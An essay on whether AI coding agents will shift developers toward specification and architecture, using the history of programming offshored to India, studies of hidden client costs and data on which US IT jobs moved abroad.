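# Will software developers become architects and specifiers? AI code generation and the economics of offshoring

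## The division between deciding what to build and writing the code

Software development includes deciding what a program should do, designing it, writing the code, testing it and maintaining it. Writing the code takes skilled people a long time, and companies have looked for cheaper ways to do it since the 1950s. From the 1970s, many turned to programmers from India and other low-wage countries, and more recently they have turned to AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little help. Many people in the industry expect both changes to leave the remaining developers spending less time writing code and more time working out exactly what to build, how to divide it into parts and whether the result is right. That expectation depends on deciding what to build and writing the code being separable jobs, which people have argued about for almost as long as there have been programmers.

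### One feature, from request to repair

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks for a rule that refunds customers who return goods within 30 days. A developer cannot build it until someone decides whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, whether a customer who used a discount code gets back the list price or the price paid, who pays the postage, and whether staff may make exceptions.

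A specification answers such questions by stating what a piece of software must do and under what constraints, precisely enough for someone else to build it. In *SWEBOK V4*, its guide to what software engineers should know, the IEEE Computer Society asks that each requirement allow only one reading, and that a check can clearly show whether the software complies. "Refunds within 30 days" meets neither condition. "A return request up to the end of the 30th calendar day after delivery pays back the amount the customer paid for that item, by the original means of payment" comes closer. The guide also warns that many requirements go unstated because users leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, the shop's manager may never tell a programmer on another continent that the warehouse refunds broken goods after any length of time, because everybody in the building already knows it.

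Architecture, which comes next, is the division of a system into parts, the interfaces between them and the decisions that are costly to reverse. Grady Booch, in his online Handbook of Software Architecture, likewise measures the significance of a design decision by the cost of changing it. The number 30 is not architecture in this sense, because a developer can change it to 60 within a minute if it is stored in one place. Architecture does include the choice between putting the rule in the website and putting it in a separate component that the customer-service desk can also use. It also includes how the shop asks the payment company to send money, and what the system does when no answer arrives. If the system simply repeats the request, some customers will get two refunds.

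Then somebody writes the code, perhaps in an afternoon. The programmer may notice that an order can arrive in two parcels on two dates, a case nobody had thought of, and will either ask the manager or quietly decide what to do. Verification follows, which means checking by reading, testing or proof that the code does what was wanted. A tester would try a return on day 30 and another on day 31, and send the same request twice. A proof would show mathematically that no sequence of requests can pay back more than the customer spent. But if the specification has the wrong starting date, the code can pass all these checks and still annoy customers. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that even perfect verification only establishes that a program meets its specification, and that arriving at a complete and consistent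 specification is the hardest part of building software.

Maintenance is everything that happens to the code later. For example, the law lengthens the return period, the shop accepts a new kind of payment, or the programmer who knew about the two parcels leaves. Brooks observed that all successful software gets changed, partly because users who like a program try it on cases it was not built for.

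### Analysts, programmers and automatic programming

The idea of dividing these steps between people is as old as the electronic computer. In the 1940s the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann described a sequence in which a mathematician finds the method, somebody draws it as a flow diagram and somebody turns each box of the diagram into machine instructions. They thought that moderate experience would make this last step "a perfectly routine operation". Their model was the US Army's way of computing artillery tables, in which people with decent arithmetic filled in sheets that mathematicians had laid out. According to *The Myth of the Coder*, a historical article in Communications of the ACM, workplaces rarely separated planning and coding in this way. At a 1954 conference at MIT, only 8 of more than 50 participants reported a distinction between programmers and coders.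 A 1959 US Department of Labor survey recorded a different division, in which a systems analyst defined the problem and its requirements, a programmer designed the detailed program, and a "coding clerk" prepared data for the machine but wrote no programs. So employers separated deciding what to build from programming, while design and coding mostly stayed with the same person. Job titles are an imprecise guide, though. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of the occupation, treats "programmer" as a label that covered everyone from the narrow technical coder to the influential "systems man".

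People selling automation could point to the separate coder as a job that computers would take over. Grace Hopper, who ran the automatic programming department of the computer maker UNIVAC, told audiences in 1954 that the coder's function would be the first human operation that the computer replaced. John Backus, who led the creation of the Fortran language at IBM, later recalled that programmers at that time worked almost entirely in machine language or assembly language, a thin shorthand for it. Compilers, which translate a more readable language into machine instructions, removed much of that drudgery, and Brooks reported that most observers credited such languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Programmers were still needed, however. According to a book review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), COBOL, a language for business programs, used English-like wording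 in the hope that managers could understand programs and cheaper staff could write them. Business analysts who tried it found the logic and the data structures as hard as before, and a new class of COBOL specialists appeared, according to Caimito's *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969* (2025). Fourth-generation languages, in which a user describes the wanted report rather than the steps to produce it, also came to be used largely by specialists. In the 1980s, design tools were marketed as able to generate whole applications from diagrams. Brooks cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who argued that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people then had, because in most cases one has to specify the method of solution and not just the problem.

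This record is a good reason to distrust any promise to end programming, but it is a weaker guide to language models than it may seem, because all the older tools required exact notation from their users. A language model accepts the refund request in the shop manager's own words and fills the gaps with guesses, some of which are good.

### How programming moved to India

Outsourcing means buying work from another company, at home or abroad. Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether to a supplier or to the firm's own staff there. *What's in a name*, from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, also uses "offshoring" for both routes. A London bank that hires a software firm in Leeds is outsourcing. If it opens its own programming office in Bangalore, it is offshoring, and if it hires a supplier in Bangalore, it is doing both. An offshore office that the firm owns is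 called a captive centre or, now more usually in India, a global capability centre. The Indian government's information bureau, PIB, describes a global capability centre as an offshore unit that delivers services to its parent organisation.

Indian software firms began by sending programmers abroad. In 1974 the American computer maker Burroughs asked its Indian sales agent, Tata Consultancy Services, to send programmers to the United States to install software for its customers. Other Indian firms copied the arrangement, which was disparagingly called "body shopping". The programmers took instructions on the customer's premises, so nobody had to write specifications detailed enough for them to work from overseas. By 1980 there were 21 such firms with exports of about $4 million a year, according to Aspray's *The Role of Policy in the Rise of the Indian Software*.

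A technical change then made it possible to send the work instead. Until the 1980s a program was tied to one manufacturer's machine. Once the industry adopted the Unix operating system, the C language and cheap workstations, a programmer could write for a client with a different make of computer. Dossani and Kenney (2008), in *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering*, argue that this let firms separate programming from architecture, design and integration, because a programmer now needed only a workstation and a specification. Tata Consultancy Services built a business on this separation, with its staff in India writing the code and foreign partners who knew the client supplying the design and specification.

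Policy changes and better telecommunications made offshoring easier over the following decade. The American chip maker Texas Instruments set up an office in Bangalore in 1985 with a satellite link to the United States. The Indian government created software parks in 1990, with less red tape and duty-free imports of equipment, and in 1991 it relaxed its rules on licences and foreign ownership. American visa changes in 1993 made it harder to send programmers abroad, so a few Indian companies moved towards keeping some staff at the client's site and the rest in India. Later, the Y2K problem meant that old programs storing years as two digits had to be repaired. *Emerging Markets*, a 2008 column in Communications of the ACM, reports that the United States raised its quota of skilled-worker visas from 65,000 to 195,000 and still could not find enough programmers, so companies sent large amounts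 of programming and maintenance to India.

The growth was very fast. Dossani and Kenney put Indian software exports at $105 million in 1990, $5.3 billion in 2000 and $12.2 billion in 2004. The share of the industry's staff who worked in India rather than at clients' sites abroad rose from 10 percent in 1988 to 41 percent in 2000 and 71 percent in 2004. Their figures for 2003 also show how closely the trade followed the line between deciding and coding:

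| Type of work | India's share of world spending, 2003 | US hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting, including architecture and design | under 1% | $80–120 |
| Applications development, mainly programming | 16.4% | $25 |

Most of these numbers come from Nasscom, the Indian industry's own association, and Dossani and Kenney point out that US government statistics on the same trade contradict them. The general pattern is probably right, but the exact figures are less reliable.

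This division shifted over time, however. Programming fell from 90 percent of Indian software exports in 1995 to about 60 percent a decade later, while engineering services, research and product development grew from 8 percent in 1999 to 23 percent in 2005. Dossani and Kenney describe two examples from their interviews with companies. Ketera Technologies, a Californian firm that provides inventory-management software, had trouble with an Indian supplier at a time when it had one architect for about 80 engineers, less than half the usual ratio. It then opened its own centre in India, where the team wrote product specifications based on what the American team had learned about the market. At the chip company Broadcom, the Bangalore office came to lead some projects, but its engineers found it difficult to understand customers' needs from a distance, and one of them would go to the United States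 for eight weeks after a product's first release. Both companies moved a good deal of specification and design abroad, but found it harder to move the work of finding out what customers wanted.

### The forecast for AI, and its rivals

By January 2026 the trade press had a word for using AI in place of distant programmers: LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) reported that employers were starting to hire fewer offshore developers and use AI instead. The fullest statement of what this might do to the developers at home comes from Oren Eini, chief executive of the database company RavenDB, in his 2026 essay *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*. (A GPU is the kind of chip on which AI models run.)

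Eini's argument starts from the offshore projects of the 2000s, which saved money but also produced failures, even when the distant team was clever and hardworking. Clients who got good results wrote detailed specifications, divided the work into pieces small enough to review, set acceptance criteria in advance and read the code that came back. This took the client's time, on top of the supplier's bill. Eini thinks AI code calls for the same discipline, because it too can look right and fail in use. When code that took six months takes six hours, he argues, the bottleneck moves to understanding the problem, dividing it into well-defined parts and reviewing the result. He is dismissive of coordinating swarms of specialised AI systems by clever messaging, and says clear boundaries between the parts of a system have always been the way to let several contributors work on it at once. He therefore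 expects people with the skills of a good engineering lead in the offshoring years to do well.

Eini writes from experience and offers no cases or figures, so the essay is best read as a hypothesis. He concedes that much of the design work used to happen "along the way", as developers came to understand a problem by coding it. He concludes that they must now do this work explicitly, but it is unclear whether they can do it well without the coding.

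He has in mind coding agents, AI systems that write code over many steps with little human input. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, describes how such an agent reads a project's files, makes a plan, runs commands and tests, revises its work when something fails and delivers a finished change. The best systems solved about 2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects, in October 2023, and 78 percent on a cleaned-up version of the test in April 2026. Somebody has already written down each problem, and hidden checks test the answer, so SWE-bench mostly measures the coding step. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

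One of three rivals to Eini's forecast is the view that specifying can't be cleanly separated from coding. Brooks, the classic source for this view, agreed with Eini that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest single part of the work. But he also thought a client, even with an engineer's help, could not specify a modern software product fully and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended prototypes and building software in small steps. AI code generation makes that easier, since the shop's manager could try three refund pages in a morning. If Brooks is right, though, developers will find out what to build by working with running code, and those who only write specifications will write worse ones.

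Others expect machines to take over specification and architecture as well. In Bhati's method, a person states an intention and an agent drafts the specification. Agents then propose and criticise designs, and a person selects one. Bhati draws this method from industry frameworks, not from measurements of what teams do. Still, Indian suppliers also began with routine programming and were doing product development within a couple of decades, and AI models have improved much faster.

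The remaining possibility is that people outside software will do the specifying themselves. Spreadsheets partly brought this about, though COBOL did not. Brooks noticed in 1987 that many jobs that would once have needed a custom program were now done routinely in spreadsheets by people who could not program. He thought that giving such people good general tools and letting them work on their own was the most powerful productivity strategy open to many organisations. With a coding agent, the shop's manager could ask for the refund rule directly. She knows the shop's policy better than any developer does, but she may not think to ask what happens when the payment company does not respond.

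## What it costs to hand programming to a distant team

Eini counts the client's own time on top of the supplier's bill, and that time can be expensive. In 2003 Hank Zupnick, chief information officer of GE Real Estate, told CIO magazine that someone working for $10,000 a year in Hyderabad could cost an American company four to eight times as much. The amount of work left for the client largely determines whether offshoring saves money, and it also determines how much the jobs of the client's own developers change.

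### The client's calculation

Offshoring a piece of work pays if

B + S + K + C + V < H

Here H is the cost of doing the whole job at home and B is the supplier's bill. The other four terms are the client extra costs, meaning everything the client spends beyond that bill. The division into four comes from Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs Between Software Projects Offshored to India*. For the online shop's refund rule, the terms would cover the following work:

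- S is specification and design. Somebody at the shop has to write down that the 30 days run from delivery, and perhaps also how the refund component connects to the rest of the system.
- K is knowledge transfer. The shop's staff teach the supplier's programmers how the business and its existing software work, including unwritten habits such as the warehouse's refunds for broken goods.
- C is coordination, which includes dividing up the tasks, arranging passwords and keeping the two teams in step.
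- V is control, or making sure that the supplier delivers what the shop wanted. Much of this is verification of the code, but it also includes watching how the supplier works.

Finding a supplier and negotiating the contract cost money too. Dibbern and his co-authors left those costs out because they were interested in what happens after signing.

In an invented example, a firm's own developers would need 100 days for a job, including specifying and checking, at 800 a day, or 80,000 in all. An Indian supplier charges 200 a day but needs 130 days because its programmers are new to the firm's systems, so its bill is 26,000. The difference of 54,000 would pay for 67.5 days of the firm's own developers' time. If they spend 40 days on the project, the firm pays 58,000 in total and saves 27.5 percent, compared with about two thirds if it paid only the supplier. If they spend 80 days, the firm pays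 90,000, which is 10,000 more than doing the work in-house.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point by very different amounts:

| Assumption | Supplier's bill | Client days that use up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 130 offshore days at 200, client days at 800 | 26,000 | 67.5 |
| Supplier needs 161 days | 32,200 | about 60 |
| The client's people cost 1,200 a day | 26,000 | 45 |
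| Supplier charges 400 a day | 52,000 | 35 |

A slow supplier adds little to the cost in this example, since 31 more days of work in India cost less than eight days of a developer's time at home. Which of its own staff the client uses matters more, because the people who can explain an old system or judge a design are usually experienced and cost more than the average developer.

The 130 days are a guess, but a plausible one. In CIO Insight's *What's The Real Cost of Your Offshore Operations?* a manager reports an average long-run productivity loss of 38 percent, which shrank to about 22 percent after four years. If an offshore day yields 22 percent less than a home day, work that takes 100 days at home takes 128 offshore. At a 38 percent loss it takes 161. One manager's figures in the trade press are only a rough check.

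In the case with 40 client days, the firm needs less than half as much of its developers' time as before, and they spend all of it specifying, explaining, coordinating and checking. This is a small example of the forecast shift from programming to specifying, and the same calculation applies when AI writes the code. Whether 40 days is realistic depends on the kind of work.

### Six projects sent from Germany to India

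Dibbern and colleagues asked why offshore projects had such different results when the wage gap was large for all of them. Earlier studies they cite put the savings at 20 to 50 percent, but also found that about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more than before.

The researchers worked with two top managers at a large German financial company, which they call FINANCE, to pick six projects from its records. All six had gone to Indian suppliers, had begun at around the same time and were of similar size. Three built new software and three maintained existing software. The researchers deliberately included some projects with apparently high extra costs and some with apparently low ones. They then held 27 interviews, most about two hours long, with project managers, team members, business staff and supplier employees. Two researchers sorted the transcripts independently and agreed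 in 85 percent of cases. They rated each project's extra costs as low, medium or high, and FINANCE's project managers later accepted the ratings.

The researchers also rated how much client-specific knowledge each project needed, meaning an understanding of procedures and systems that existed only at FINANCE.

| Project | Work sent to India | Client-specific knowledge needed | Client extra costs |
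|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTEND | Replacing two old current-account systems with one | High | High |
| CORPORATEPAY | New billing system for large corporate payments | High | High |
| INTERCHANGE | Testing, then maintaining, an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| SUBSIDPAY | Maintaining a heavily customised payment package | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| CORPACCESS | Maintaining the software that gives corporate customers access to electronic payments | Medium | Low |
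| WEBPORT | New web portal with information on capital-market products | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The FRONTEND project shows how large the extra costs can become. The old account systems had grown over almost 30 years and contained business rules that even the department using them no longer knew about. The documentation was enormous but had gaps, and only a few people understood how everything fitted together. FINANCE had hoped that the supplier could recover the rules by running its own analysis tools over the old code, but the supplier's staff kept needing help. The business case had assumed that the supplier would do 60 percent of the work, but according to a FINANCE employee on the business side, FINANCE did 70 percent. Its developers took on design work that the contract had given to the supplier, and some flew to India to help with the testing. FINANCE also hired two German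 consultants who already knew its systems. Verification even required FINANCE to do some of the coding it was paying to hand over. It wrote its own implementation, which the contract did not require, because it could not otherwise tell whether the supplier's solution was right.

In CORPORATEPAY the supplier was also responsible for the functional specification. FINANCE inspected the specification at the end of a phase, found many gaps, and took back everything except the programming, which stayed in India. The project manager said that coordinating the supplier's people who had come to Germany took three additional employees and easily added 600,000 euros to the costs. FINANCE's staff became specifiers and supervisors of other people's code, much as Eini would predict, but as a rescue measure after an attempt to hand over more of the work had failed.

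Building WEBPORT required little knowledge of FINANCE, because the software did not follow any of the company's own procedures. A German firm analysed the requirements, and the Indian supplier designed, coded and tested the portal. FINANCE still had to specify precisely what it wanted, but the extra costs stayed fairly low.

CORPACCESS is the exception in the table, because it needed more knowledge than WEBPORT but took less effort from FINANCE. Dibbern and colleagues attribute this to experience: the supplier's project leader and another team member had worked on a related FINANCE project and knew the surrounding systems. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. A domestic supplier had maintained the software earlier, so somebody had probably already explained it to outsiders. CORPACCESS was also the only one of the six projects in which FINANCE paid for time and materials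 rather than a fixed price, and a supplier paid by the hour has less reason to leave work to the client.

### Explaining the business or writing it down

Building software takes knowledge of the client's business and of how to write programs. Offshoring puts the two in different companies, or at least different countries, and somebody has to bring them back together. Dibbern and colleagues borrow a distinction from management theory between two ways of doing this.

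With knowledge transfer, the client teaches the supplier the business. The shop's manager would explain how returns, parcels and discounts work, and the programmers could then write the refund specification themselves. They might also notice the order that arrives in two parcels. With knowledge substitution, the client writes a specification, or even a design, detailed enough for programmers to follow without understanding the shop. The economist Harold Demsetz, whom Dibbern and colleagues quote, described this as direction taking the place of education.

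Knowledge transfer is expensive at the start but can help with later jobs if the people who learned something stay. At FINANCE they often did not, and staff on all three maintenance projects and on CORPORATEPAY complained about turnover. One key person at CORPORATEPAY's supplier learned a great deal and then left for good. SUBSIDPAY's supplier began projects with experts from its "centres of excellence" and later replaced them with less experienced local staff, so FINANCE's employees explained the same things repeatedly. FRONTEND had high extra costs even though its supplier reported losing only 7 to 8 percent of its staff a year, against an Indian average of about 30 percent.

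Substitution partly protects the client against turnover, because a document stays when a person leaves. But the client has to write a new one for every job and can only write down what it knows and can put into words. INTERCHANGE's project manager estimated that 60 percent of the knowledge about the system was on paper and the rest in people's heads. Four outside consultants wrote detailed specifications at the start of that project, but FINANCE's staff still spent a lot of time explaining.

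Even when the client can write everything down, writing the specifications may cost as much as the coding would have. *Cost Savings in Global Software Engineering* (Šmite, Calefato and Wohlin, 2015) includes a comment by Tormod Svensen, an operations director at DNV GL Software, whose company once tried to offshore pure coding. The company spent so much time writing specifications and verifying the results that it gained nothing. It also realised that writing code was a small part of what it did to earn money from its software.

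Research on other offshore work supports Eini's advice to draw clear boundaries between the parts of a system. Larsen (2016), in *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, analysed a survey of Danish and Swedish firms and found that an activity performed worse abroad when the firm had misjudged the cost of moving it. The damage was smaller where the firm had divided the work into modules with standard interfaces, and larger where the home and foreign teams had to keep talking to each other. He argues that a self-contained team can solve its own problems without involving everyone else.

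Rai, Maruping and Venkatesh (2009), in *Offshore Information Systems Project Success*, seem to suggest the opposite. They studied 155 projects that one large Indian supplier carried out for American clients. Budget overruns were smaller and clients more satisfied when the two sides visited each other, when a client representative sat on the project team and when the client trusted the supplier. Trust may partly result from a project going well, so its own effect is hard to tell. But Rai and colleagues chose custom-built systems that depended on unwritten knowledge about the client's business, where nobody could have settled everything in advance. Larsen measured something narrower, how much damage a wrong cost estimate does. Both results fit the view that clear interfaces help where the client can say exactly what it wants, and conversation helps otherwise.

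### Gaps in knowledge rather than cheating

According to Oliver Williamson's transaction cost economics, clients face extra costs because no contract can cover everything and some suppliers will exploit the gaps. A supplier might invest too little in the project, for example, or quietly use programmers assigned to the client on work for other customers. The temptation is greatest when the supplier must learn things it can't use elsewhere, so a client with unusual systems has to watch its supplier closely. On the rival knowledge-based view of the firm, the same costs arise even when the supplier is honest, because people who don't understand the client's business make mistakes.

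Dibbern and colleagues tested the two explanations and found little sign of cheating. FINANCE's employees saw the suppliers' programmers as highly motivated, even in FRONTEND and CORPORATEPAY. The software often disappointed because the programmers did not understand what FINANCE needed or the logic of its systems, and FINANCE then spent more time finding errors than it had planned. The main exception was staffing, as many programmers came straight from university and suppliers moved people between projects. The researchers regard this as a kind of opportunism because the suppliers should have disclosed it before signing the contract.

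A penalty clause cannot help a programmer learn a business rule that FINANCE itself has forgotten. A tougher contract would have been the obvious remedy if the suppliers had mostly been cheating, but most of the trouble had other causes. Five of the six contracts had a fixed price, which limited what FINANCE paid the supplier but not the hours its own staff worked.

Several FINANCE employees said that the suppliers' programmers rarely admitted when they had not understood something and followed specifications without questioning them. They blamed Indian working culture. FINANCE responded by asking the programmers to explain tasks back in their own words and to show partial results early. It is doubtful how much of this was about culture. A representative of CORPORATEPAY's supplier said that culture was never a problem, and the researchers, who were German or had studied in Germany, admit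 that they may have been biased. Young recruits in any country might hesitate to question a bank's instructions. Physical distance caused more obvious trouble, because complicated questions that a sketch on paper would have settled took several rounds of calls and emails.

The study has serious limits. It covers one client, one industry and one pair of countries, and the researchers chose the projects for contrast, so the sample doesn't show how common high extra costs are. More importantly, FINANCE never recorded how many hours its people spent supporting the suppliers, and INTERCHANGE's project manager said nobody had revisited the business case after writing it. The ratings therefore rest on what people remembered and chose to mention. Dibbern and colleagues also compared offshored projects only with one another, so they cannot say whether FRONTEND would have gone better at home. FINANCE's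 own developers would also have struggled with an account system that had 30 years of forgotten rules.

### How often offshoring saves less than planned

In *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring*, Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013) used survey data on 531 activities that 183 American and European firms had moved abroad. For each activity, they compared the saving the firm had expected with the saving it achieved, both as a share of total costs. Savings fell short by an average of 6.7 percentage points. They met expectations in 52 percent of cases, fell short by up to 10 points in 27 percent, and fell short by more than 10 points in 21 percent.

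That is less dramatic than FRONTEND. In the invented example above, 6.7 points of 80,000 would be 5,360, or fewer than seven client days beyond those the firm had planned. A firm that expected to save 40 percent and saved 33 percent has still cut its costs substantially. But the average is an imperfect measure of hidden costs. The researchers dropped the few cases in which savings had beaten expectations, which raises the average shortfall. Managers reported the savings themselves, and if other firms kept records as poorly as FINANCE did, they will have missed some of their own staff's hours, which lowers it. Only 22 percent of the activities were IT services, and many of the others were call centres, engineering and administrative work, so the figure is not specific to programming.

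Firms that used an outside supplier fell short of their expected savings by 7.9 points on average, and firms that used their own offshore staff, in captive centres, by 5.3 points. Both groups achieved about the same savings, but the firms that outsourced had expected more. With outside suppliers, the shortfall grew with the complexity of the task. In captive centres, it grew with the number of countries, activities and people involved, but task complexity made no clear difference. This may be because a firm's own employees can learn its business over years, as Ketera's engineers in India did, although Larsen and colleagues did not test this directly.

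There is surprisingly little evidence for software alone. Šmite and colleagues went through more than 500 papers on software development across several countries and found only 14 with evidence on whether it had saved money, with results split almost evenly. None gave the salaries, staff numbers and productivity figures needed to redo the calculation. At one extreme, the electronics company Philips found that more than 200 projects spread over several sites cost two to three times as much as development in one place. At the other, a Norwegian client saved 35 to 40 percent by having a Russian supplier continue the development of its payroll system.

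In one of the 14 papers, on projects at the phone maker Nokia, all three simple projects saved money, as did six of nine moderately complex ones and four of six complex ones. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that complexity makes offshoring riskier without ruling it out. Dibbern and colleagues' results would explain some of the variation, because a technically complex job may need less knowledge of the client than a simple-looking one.

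*What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?* (Smite and Van Solingen, 2015) followed a Dutch software company that worked with an Indian supplier. Comparing salaries alone could suggest savings of up to 90 percent. With costs such as travel, misunderstandings and teaching included, an hour of the Indian team's work took three years to become about as cheap as an hour at home. The company needed five years to get close to breaking even, presumably because it first had to earn back its early losses. The largest cost it had to control was teaching the replacements for people who had left the Indian team. A one-year project ends long before such teaching pays off, so a short job suits offshoring only if the client can specify it without teaching the supplier much.

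## Which software jobs left rich countries and which stayed

The cost of explaining and checking work depends on the job as well as the project. A company can send a programmer's work to Hyderabad more easily than the work of the technician who replaces its broken servers. Economists used differences like this to predict which jobs would leave rich countries, and records of the American IT workforce show that these predictions did well for programmers. The predictions give less support to the idea that the remaining developers became specifiers, because they are based on whether a job requires somebody to be present, and people can write specifications almost anywhere.

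### Ranking jobs by how well they travel

*How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, a 2007 paper by the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, ranks 817 American occupations on a widely used scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the easiest to move abroad. The ranking is based on whether workers could deliver their results electronically over a long distance with little loss of quality. Economists call such work tradable. Blinder used O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks and activities of each occupation.

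Blinder first asked whether the worker must be close to a particular place in the United States. Child carers and dentists must, so they score 25 or less. For other jobs, he asked whether the worker must be close to the rest of the work unit. Programmers need not be, and they and similar occupations score 76 or more. If workers must be with their unit, he asked whether the whole unit must stay in the country. Shipping clerks score between 26 and 50 because their unit must stay. Most factory workers score between 51 and 75 because a company can move the factory. Within these ranges, he placed each occupation mainly by how much personal contact it involves. Sales managers score only 26 because they spend much of their time persuading customers and motivating staff.

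Blinder gives programmers a score of 100, the same as data-entry clerks. The two jobs require very different amounts of training, and in general Blinder found almost no correlation between an occupation's score and its workers' education or pay. His criterion is also separate from routineness, which other economists had used to predict which jobs computers would take over. A pharmaceutical scientist's work, for example, is hard to reduce to rules but easy to do in another country. A job with a low score is therefore hard to offshore, but not necessarily hard to automate.

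The scores are informed opinions. Blinder hired a human-resources professional to rank the occupations without seeing his ranking, and they agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases. For the 202 occupations that both thought movable, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. A mechanical formula based on O*NET matched Blinder's ranking even less well, and it put telemarketers, who work by phone, among the harder jobs to move. The gap between systems analysts, who score 93, and software engineers, who score 74, is therefore a matter of judgement, although later research relied heavily on it.

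Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs in 2004 could move abroad within a decade or two, but he stressed that far fewer would. The Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* objected that employment had risen between 2002 and 2005 in 18 of 22 large occupations on his list. But three years is a short test of a forecast for up to two decades, and the 22 were simply the largest occupations in his ranking, including some, such as sales managers, that he thought very hard to move. *Offshore Miscalculations* still found it plausible that programming jobs could move abroad.

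### What changed in American IT departments

Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *Now IT's Personal*, tested the theory using data on individual companies. They could not tell from government data which firms employed IT staff abroad, so they used a late-2006 sample of about a million people on a professional networking site to identify US public companies with IT workers in India. They also obtained the job histories of about 500,000 IT workers in the United States, or 10 to 15 percent of the total, from a careers site and used them to reconstruct each firm's mix of IT jobs for every year from 1995 to 2006.

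The study counted a firm as offshoring if the sample contained at least one of its IT workers in India, which it treated as a sign of a captive centre. It matched job titles to Blinder's scores and counted jobs scoring 92 or more as tradable.

| Share of US IT staff in tradable jobs | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a captive centre in India | 44% | 36% |
| Other firms | 45% | 48% |

The share was almost the same in the two groups at the start. Over the period it fell by 8 points at firms with Indian offices and rose by 3 points at the others. Tambe and Hitt chose the cut-off of 92 because most of the change seemed to happen there. Choosing a cut-off this way can make a result look stronger, but cut-offs of 85 and 75 produced slightly larger effects.

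These figures describe the mix of jobs, not their number. Suppose a firm has 1,000 IT workers in the United States, 440 of them in tradable jobs. The tradable share would fall from 44 to 36 percent if the firm cut 125 of those 440 jobs, or if it kept all its workers and hired 222 more managers, salespeople and network administrators. Tambe and Hitt say they cannot determine from their study how offshoring affected total demand for any IT skill.

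The gap also doesn't prove that Indian offices caused the change. Firms that had them were larger, averaging about 3,200 American IT workers against about 550 at other firms. A company might also have opened an office in India because it already planned to do less programming at home. The difference was still 8 points after controlling for size, industry, sales growth and the education and experience of the staff. When Tambe and Hitt looked only at changes from one year to the next, a new captive centre was associated with a fall of about one point a year.

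They also used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a firm more or less likely to open an Indian office but has no other connection with the mix of jobs at home. If firms that the instrument pushes towards India also end up with fewer tradable jobs, the office is the likely reason. Tambe and Hitt used two instruments:

- The number of the firm's other employees abroad, because a firm that already pays for an overseas office can add programmers to it cheaply.
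- The share of its IT staff with a security clearance, because firms cannot send secret work to another country.

The estimated effect rose to 13 points with these instruments, but both are open to question. A company with thousands of employees abroad may need more managers and network specialists at home, with or without Indian programmers. Defence contractors may also want an unusual mix of IT staff for reasons unrelated to India. Tambe and Hitt therefore tried two instruments from outside the firm, the concentration of its industry and how common Indian offices were among its competitors, and the estimate fell to 6.5 points. They conclude that their main figure is probably too low, but that depends on which instruments one trusts, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

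Two comparisons strengthen the explanation. IT staff in countries other than India had no visible effect on the mix of US jobs, so the result is not just a feature of large global companies. The effect came from technical staff in India, while the estimate for managers there was small and uncertain.

The overall result came mainly from companies that use IT to support some other business. In the industry group that includes software and computer services, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Tambe and Hitt suggest that a firm selling IT services may need programmers and client-facing staff in both countries, which makes it less practical to split the two kinds of work neatly between them. A bank like FINANCE is therefore a better example of their result than a software company.

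Offshoring affected hourly workers, many of them contractors, the most. In 2006 their share of the IT workforce was 2 to 3 percentage points lower at offshoring firms than elsewhere, a shortfall of about one in six hourly jobs. Earlier case studies that Tambe and Hitt cite suggest this was because contractors mostly wrote programs, while permanent staff also dealt with users, suppliers and projects. Contractors are also easier to dismiss. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because people reported how they were paid only in 2006 and the difference was barely significant. The difference remained when Tambe and Hitt left out help-desk and other support workers and looked only at managers, programmers and analysts.

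### Systems analysts on the programmers' side of the line

Blinder gave systems analysts, who have defined problems and requirements since the 1950s, 93 points for offshorability, compared with 100 for programmers. Tambe and Hitt accordingly counted systems analysts' jobs as tradable, though people who compare AI with offshoring often assume that the coding went abroad and the specifying stayed. Tambe and Hitt expected the jobs of project managers, salespeople and network administrators to stay, because those jobs require meeting people or handling machines.

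An analyst in Chennai can email a specification, such as an online shop's refund rule, as easily as a programmer there can deliver the code. It is harder to have the conversation from Chennai in which the shop's manager happens to mention the warehouse's unwritten habits. Offshoring favoured the people who could have that conversation. Some of them were good at turning it into a precise specification, but others worked in sales or management and never had to write one.

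Tambe and Hitt set Blinder's scores beside official employment figures, which show how the occupations fared in the years when offshoring grew fastest. The table gives Blinder's own score for systems analysts.

| Occupation | Blinder's score | US jobs, 2001 | US jobs, 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 | 501,550 | 396,020 | −21% |
| Computer systems analysts | 93 | 448,270 | 446,460 | about 0 |
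| Database administrators | 75 | 104,250 | 109,840 | +5% |
| Software engineers | 74 | 623,210 | 801,580 | +29% |
| Network administrators | 50 | 126,060 | 203,710 | +62% |

Blinder's theory predicts the order correctly but not the sizes. He gave systems analysts almost the same score as programmers, yet the number of analysts did not fall. *How Offshoring Affects IT Workers* (Tambe and Hitt, 2010) reports a similar difference in a late-2007 survey of about 3,000 hiring managers. Among firms that sent any work abroad, over 30 percent had moved programming or software development, but only 15.5 percent had moved systems analysis. Blinder probably rated the analysts' job as more portable than it was. Analysts have to talk to the people who will use a system, and Broadcom's engineers in Bangalore found that difficult even when they led a project.

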